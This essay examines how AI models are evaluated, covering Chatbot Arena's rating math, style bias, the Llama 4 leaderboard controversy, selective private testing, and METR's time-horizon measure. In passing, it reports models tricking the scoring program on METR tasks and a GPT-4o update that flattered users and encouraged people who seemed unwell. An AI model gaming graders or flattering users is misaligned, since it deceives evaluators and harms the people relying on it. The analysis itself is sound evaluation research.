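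All these ideas eventually succeeded, and an idea that benchmarks ended for good would have left no famous paper to cite. Lotfi and colleagues accept that they can't name the ideas that were lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will matter, and they cite a 2020 analysis by Klinger and colleagues that found the range of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. The comparison is a good argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't show how much to keep. Protecting unpromising work takes money and reviewers' time that could go to better work, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves suggest time limits on the protection.

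In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of seriousness, which favours rich laboratories and puts small, simple ideas at a disadvantage. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers work out what pattern an idea predicts and then design an experiment to look for it. For example, a method called mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. If the idea is right, the network's answer should change smoothly as a picture goes from all cat to all dog, and a researcher can check this without beating any record. The proposal is sensible, but the paper's three illustrations are all well-known work. They show that ideas of this kind can do well under the present system, but give little indication of how many others reviewers rejected.

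### Donoho's defence of shared challenges

The statistician David Donoho argued in 2024 that the way AI researchers work speeds up discovery. According to Lotfi and colleagues, he calls this approach "frictionless reproducibility" and says it combines shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. A researcher can download the data and code behind the best result, run the code, change one part and quickly find out whether the change helped. If it did, everyone else can start from the improved version.

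This account of why progress was fast is convincing, and few critics dispute it. Koch and colleagues note that shared datasets also let poorer institutions take part without paying to build their own. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many objections, including that benchmarks give large technology companies an advantage, but still calls the success of benchmarks in driving progress an "undeniable fact".

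Benchmarks may affect the direction of research as well as its speed. In a reply to Donoho, Recht compared machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm, a program that improves its answers by trial and error, and said that it "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". Researchers can't use this method on a problem without a score that rises with each small improvement, so they may not work on that problem.

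Researchers could also adopt Donoho's three ingredients separately, sharing data and code without ranking anybody. Some of the speed surely comes from sharing alone, as the release of BERT suggests. Competition adds a quick way to decide which of many small changes to copy, but it is also the part that makes researchers reluctant to try something that will score badly for years.

### Would the field have narrowed anyway?

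Nobody has been able to observe AI research without benchmarks. Between 2012 and 2020, while researchers competed for scores, processors also became cheaper, datasets grew, companies took over much of the funding and deep learning kept working. A correlation over those years can't separate the effect of competition from the effects of these other changes. Interviews can show that a researcher felt pressure from reviewers, but not what that researcher would have done without it.

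Comparing fields is more informative, and the result does not fit the critics' account well. The language researchers at Waterloo were the only ones who reported pressure to match the state of the art, yet in the Papers With Code data, concentration on a few datasets grew most slowly in language. This evidence is thin because it compares what three people reported in the 2020s with papers from 2015 to 2020. Language datasets may also be easier to make, as Koch and colleagues suggest. Still, if competition for scores were the main cause of concentration, we would expect concentration to have grown fastest in language.

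Benchmarks probably narrowed researchers' choice of test data more than their choice of methods. Cheap processors and corporate money would have favoured deep learning even without benchmarks, but they cannot explain why researchers who had built datasets for their own problem so often tested on someone else's. The need for a number that reviewers would recognise explains this fairly well.

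## What happened when models were ranked by human votes?

By 2023 the most popular AI products were chatbots, and fixed tests suited them badly because requests such as softening an angry email or planning a week in Lisbon have no single right answer. A group of researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, decided to ask users to judge the replies instead. In May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced a website for this purpose and published its first ranking.

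A visitor to the Chatbot Arena site types any question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, and that these votes agreed well with experts' votes. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single answer from each model.

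Visitors bring their own questions, which keeps the test fresh but also makes it reflect their interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The Arena rating is a fairly direct measure of what these visitors like in a short exchange, and a proxy for almost anything else.

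### From votes to ratings

The Arena first used the Elo system, which chess players have used for over 60 years. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

For a lead of 20 points, $10^{-20/400}$ is about 0.891, so the leading model's chance of winning a vote is $1/1.891$, or 52.9%, and it would lose about 47 of every 100 votes on average. For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.562, and the chance is 64.0%.

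After each vote, the system moves A's rating towards the result:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - P_A),$$

where $P_A$ is the predicted chance and $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and a half for a tie. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the site's code, which set $K$ to 4. A model that was 100 points ahead gained about 1.4 points by winning and lost about 2.6 by losing.

These running updates give recent votes more weight. That makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but a given version of a model normally stays the same. It also means that the same votes in a different order produce different ratings. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, at first dealt with this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times. In December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, it changed to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. Each model gets a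 strength $\xi$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}.$$

A computer finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Multiplying the strengths by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, and adding a constant puts them on the Elo scale, so leads of 20 and 100 points still correspond to expected win rates of 52.9% and 64.0%. The ranking hardly changed, but the estimates of uncertainty became much better.

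The uncertainty in ratings is large compared with the gaps between leading models. With 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 10 points, which is half of a 20-point lead. Arena, as the site is now called, therefore publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, but headlines about a new number one usually omit the range.

### What was a high rating worth?

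AI companies openly competed for first place. Singh and colleagues describe a week in November 2024 when a Google model took the lead on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and Google regained the lead with another model on the 21st. Developing a new model takes longer than a day, so the companies must have had several versions ready. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place.

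Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets, let people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. They settle the bets by the Arena leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that investors were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. His claim is plausible, but it would be more convincing if he had named an investor who did this.

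The leaderboard's founders turned the project into a company in April 2025, promising that LMArena, its name at the time, would stay neutral. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it raised $100 million that May and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that by October it had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The ranking is free to read, and the company earns its income from paid evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put that income at $100 million a year by June.

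The company therefore sells a service to the industry it ranks. This gives it a reason to keep large developers happy, but also to protect its credibility, since few would pay for evaluations from a company whose ranking nobody believed.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that governments and journalists often cite, also used the ratings in 2025 to compare American and Chinese models. It reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025.

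These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero on the Arena's scale is arbitrary. Leading models then had ratings between about 1,100 and 1,400, so the lead had fallen from roughly 100 points to roughly 20. If LMSYS had added 1,000 points to every rating, the same votes would have produced leads of about 5% and 1%. Win rates are more informative. Voters had preferred the best American model about 64 times in 100, and a year later they preferred it about 53 times in 100.

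That is a real change, and the Index found similar narrowing on conventional benchmarks such as MMLU. But a near tie in short conversations is weak evidence of which country has more computing power or better unreleased models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already caused alarm in Washington about Chinese AI with its R1 model in January 2025, three months before the Index appeared, so the number probably did not create that alarm.

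### Do longer answers win?

Some of the 2024 rankings puzzled users. OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4o mini ranked level with much larger models, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined whether the length and formatting of the answers could explain these results.

The method, called style control, adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

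$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}.$$

$z_1$ is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, rescaled so that the four effects are comparable. The division matters because 20 extra words are a big difference between answers of 20 and 40 words but hardly noticeable between answers of 500 and 520. The other three terms do the same for headings, bold text and lists. The computer estimates the weights $\gamma$ together with the strengths $\xi$, so a model no longer gets credit for votes its style would be expected to win.

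Length mattered far more than formatting, with a weight of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A typical difference in length was worth about 43 points on the rating scale, so the longer of two otherwise evenly matched answers would win 56% of the time. With style control, xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. OpenAI's latest version of GPT-4o stayed first.

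LMSYS called the analysis observational. A longer answer may win because it is padded or because it explains its reasoning, and the regression can't separate these effects. Style control could therefore remove some credit that a model deserved. An experiment that showed people long and short versions of the same answer would provide stronger evidence, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials.

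Even so, the site made style control the default for its main text leaderboard in 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site left the adjustment off the search leaderboard that August because style seemed to work differently there. In May 2026 it corrected one group of votes for two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the voter had just been talking to.

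### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the launch announcement gave an Arena rating of 1,417 for a version of one of them, Maverick. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled this version "experimental", but many people assumed it was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

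The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. Its answers in them were longer and livelier than the public model's. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They then tested the public version, which ranked about 32nd.

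In January 2026, after leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Few episodes in AI show so clearly how a metric can influence developers. Meta developed a version that did well with voters, then released a different one. A company might reasonably try a chattier style and decide against it, but that would not explain why Meta advertised the score of the version it didn't release.

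The operators tightened their rules. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a launch score for a model that is not yet generally available must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

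Singh and colleagues published their criticism of the Arena at the end of the same month. Many of them worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. Their data covered 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers.

Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing, in which a developer could put several unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names, see their scores, and publish only the score of the version it released. They collected contests from January to March 2025 and identified the anonymous models by asking them who had made them, though models sometimes answer this incorrectly. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for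 questions about images. They also counted 10 from Google and found none from universities. Baidu had opened 30 accounts to get extra attempts at ImageNet, but the Arena's operators allowed developers to make extra attempts.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates the rating, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests five versions, each with a true rating of 1,300. Each collects about 1,200 votes, so the standard error is 10 points, and the scores are 1,289, 1,294, 1,301, 1,304 and 1,312. They average 1,300, but the company publishes only the 1,312. If a rival submits one model with a true rating of 1,305 and it scores exactly that, it will rank lower even though it is better.

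If a company tests $N$ equally good versions of a model and reports only the best score, that score will be too high by an average of $\sigma m_N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $m_N$ is about 1.16 for five versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27, so with a standard error of 10 points, the company would gain about 12, 15 or 20 points by luck alone. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. That part is about half when the true differences are about as large as the errors.

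Singh and colleagues ran a simulation that produced larger gains, but their paper summarizes it inconsistently. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a box of findings reports about 100 points from testing ten.

The researchers also tried the strategy on the site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty on each score was about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only the better score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so voters probably preferred one version.

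### Who gets the votes?

Developers also learn from the Arena, because the site sends visitors' questions to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

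The questions are valuable because some of them repeat. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small-to-medium language model, changing only how much of the final training data came from the Arena. They tested each version on 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of an older Meta model.

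| Share of training data from the Arena | Contests won | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the paper's headline figure. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the improvement was specific to the Arena.

The first finding is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena questions. The second is weaker, because even tens of thousands of example conversations would probably not teach a model much more law or chemistry. Its MMLU score could stay flat even if its answers to people really improved. Open-ended questions from a different group of users would have been a better check.

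Retiring old models causes a further problem. The operators officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. The questions also changed over time, with those in Russian, for example, rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on the old questions, and its old results still affect the ratings of the models it was compared with. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

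### What the operators changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. The operators said their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. By the operators' count, open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity. They objected that the training experiment had used an AI judge instead of human votes, and that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

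The operators have the better case on the arithmetic. Their 11 points is close to what the formula above gives for 3,000 votes, and new votes dilute the error. If a model enters the public ranking 20 points too high and then collects nine times as many votes as it had before, the excess falls to about 2 points. But companies announce their scores on launch day, before most of those votes exist. Also, although the offer is open to everyone, it mainly helps companies with 27 versions to test.

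The site has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. It publishes a list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to pairings that appear very often. In September 2025 it began marking scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. This deals with much of the statistical problem for readers who notice the label.

Arena has not adopted the main recommendation, which was to publish the score of every version tested. As of October 2026, its policy still lets developers test multiple versions, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena also sends developers conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models. The operators argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality, but if voters reward length and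 cheerfulness, the tests help developers find the most ingratiating version.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies can also train models for approval without a leaderboard. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. In some conversations it encouraged people who seemed to be unwell. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

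In early May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that it believed this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and released the update anyway.

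OpenAI's account of the update gives the Arena no role, and no public evidence connects them, although the update resembles the Llama 4 case and came within a month of it. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models on the Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and introduced a version of style control for emotional tone. Competition for votes may have encouraged this trend, but the update suggests another explanation, that developers were trying to please their own customers. LMArena had collected about 3 million votes in two years, while ChatGPT had around 500 million users a week, each with a thumbs-up button.

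## What does the task-length horizon measure?

Most votes on the Arena concerned a single answer. By 2025 AI companies were also selling agents, models that use a computer to do jobs with many steps, and a vote on one answer is weak evidence of whether an agent can finish several hours of programming. METR, a non-profit evaluator, proposed a measure of this ability in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Hours are easier to grasp than benchmark percentages, and people soon cited METR's chart of horizons against release dates in arguments about investment and regulation.

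### How METR computes it

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. A task must also be one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a long task because each repair exposes the next fault.

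METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR throws out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people attempt a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, though, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate of how long the task takes.

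Each model then attempts every task six times. METR staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct those scores. The time a model takes doesn't affect its score.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\beta$. METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve, at the point where it crosses 80%.

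The task-length horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that a model can work alone for two hours. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may run for twenty minutes.

### A worked example: GPT-5

METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, recorded both at the time. The curve has only two unknowns, so these two numbers determine all of it. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, which gives

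$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(137/25)} = \frac{1.386}{2.454} \approx 0.565.$$

Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of failure by about 1.76, which corresponds to a logistic slope of about 0.57. This is close to the average slope of roughly 0.6 that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the original suite.

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 1.81 doublings beyond the horizon, so

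$$p(480) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.565 \times 1.81}} \approx 0.26.$$

A model with a horizon of a little over two hours should succeed on about a quarter of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The curve relating success rate to task length slopes gently, so it reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because its suite has far too few tasks to support them.

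The 26% is an average over very different tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Asking GPT-5 again is therefore unlikely to help much with the kind of task it consistently fails.

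The eight-hour figure also depends on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a simpler rule, under which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two methods ranked the models similarly. But for a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the exponential rule gives a success rate of $2^{-480/137}$, or about 9%, on eight-hour tasks. We can't use METR's 80% figure to decide which curve is right, because it comes from the logistic one.

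### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds to about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

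Between these two estimates METR had changed the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the first revision, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and had these effects on the estimated horizons:

| Model | Horizon on the 2025 tasks | Horizon on the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
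| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR's new tasks lowered its time-horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, although the models themselves had not changed. This makes progress look faster, and the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and admits it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

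Even so, the acceleration is probably real. On the original tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days (3.6 months).

The November update added much longer tasks, and some with no clear right answer. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. An increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, roughly in line with a doubling time of 3.6 months given that the tasks differ. The original paper's trend implied that models would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours, they would reach it in about September 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2028 if it doubled every seven.

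### Twelve hours, or anywhere from five to 66

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task-length horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes such intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random set of tasks from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. Its upper bound here is more than 12 times its lower bound, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the original pace.

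The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the suite. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails, but it had only 31 that take people eight hours or more, and human timings for just five of those. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, therefore declined to take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. The new estimate still persuaded her that this guess was much too conservative. That seems the right way to use the estimate, which is too imprecise to distinguish 8 hours from 20 but was surprisingly high for so early in the year.

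In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Two people per task would also be a small sample.

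### How good are the human times?

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to how people use the chart. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), METR's general answer to its critics, concedes much of this. In it, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, writes that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. A 50% horizon of four hours doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than four hours, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either. Estimating a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions,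 waiting and checking the output, which is closer to what METR's separate trial of developers' productivity measured. Kwa still defends the rate of improvement on software and research tasks. So Witkin and METR disagree less about whether the trend supports conclusions about jobs than about how much it is worth if it doesn't.

The human timing is probably the weakest part of the method, and its errors can make the times either too long or too short. METR's contractors are new to each task, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project, and the best engineers at AI companies would be faster still. But METR discards failed attempts, which shortens the average, since someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. The average times also depend on the choice of mean, and would be about 25% longer with an arithmetic mean.

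In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human task times could change the results. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

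The trend is less sensitive to errors in METR's human task times than the horizons are. If METR overstated every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the proportional error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose METR timed its shortest tasks correctly but overstated its longest tenfold, with the error growing steadily in between. Tasks that seemed to span a factor of 10,000 in length would really span a factor of 1,000. Progress across that range would be three tenfold increases instead of four, so a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about 9.3 months.

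An error like that is quite possible, because METR timed so few people on its long tasks. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that the 2025 speed-up could partly come from misjudging how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler suggests the error could go the other way. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, their times would be too short and the true trend would be even faster. The public data can't show whether this happened.

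### The flat stretch between two minutes and half an hour

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by estimating how hard each task was for the models directly, from the record of which models solved it. Examiners use the same technique, called item-response theory, to work out the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. Their simpler version replaces the straight line with a curve $f$ that may bend but never turn downwards:

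$$p_j(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta f(\log_2 t) - \alpha_j}}.$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that model $j$ succeeds, and $\alpha_j$ is its ability. If METR's assumption were correct, $f$ would come out straight.

The line relating task length to difficulty for the models is close to straight for most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

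To test the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Its predictions were better than those of the best straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch changes the results for earlier models more than for current ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

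They also plotted the models' abilities $\alpha_j$ on a suitable scale without converting them into human time. The points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be an excellent record of general ability on these tasks, with an axis in hours that is somewhat misleading in the middle. That matters for construct validity because the hours are why people outside the field pay attention to the chart. Longer tasks could also bring another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. Until somebody runs the same check on the tasks METR added in November, the 27-hour horizon is hard to compare with earlier ones.

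### Tasks that a program can mark

A model's horizon can be very different outside software. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. The measure stops making sense in fields where human time hardly predicts success. METR treats the relationship as too weak if, for more than half of the models, $\beta$ is below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. METR found little correlation for questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

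Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They don't require knowing a company's older code, negotiating with colleagues or guessing what a manager wants. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that measured performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The task-length horizon is also subject to a version of Goodhart's problem. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for answers that a program can check. METR's tasks also need a program to mark them, so they resemble the exercises on which developers train most heavily. Kwa points out that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than developers have, which is hard. The overestimate can arise without anyone cheating, even when the test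 questions are private.

The November update was partly an attempt to get away from such tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. Models did worse on tasks requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. On test design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 improved to "borderline above the bar", from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a doubling time is difficult to calculate from grades like these, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

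### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how well their models do tasks that employees needed done. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

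OpenAI's follow-up that November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave a more sober account of where its agents still struggle. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Both announcements can be true, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task can still fail at half of the three-hour ones, as we would expect from the gentle slope of METR's curve.

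In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to dispute forecasts based on METR's chart. He took models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and converted them into METR-style horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The best model available on 1 September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies company horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

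The larger ratios are less fair than the smaller ones because they compare one company's models with the best from any developer. An addendum to Naam's article addresses this objection, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and two others.

The Epoch index might not be the ideal measure, and METR's update is a problem for Naam. The 26.7 hours is meant to be an 80% horizon. Two months later, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, and 80% horizons are usually about five times shorter. That would make the best 80% horizon around five hours, or 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a very large gap. But much of the 133-fold gap seems to come from converting the index to hours, so it is stronger evidence against extrapolating from the index than against METR's measurements.

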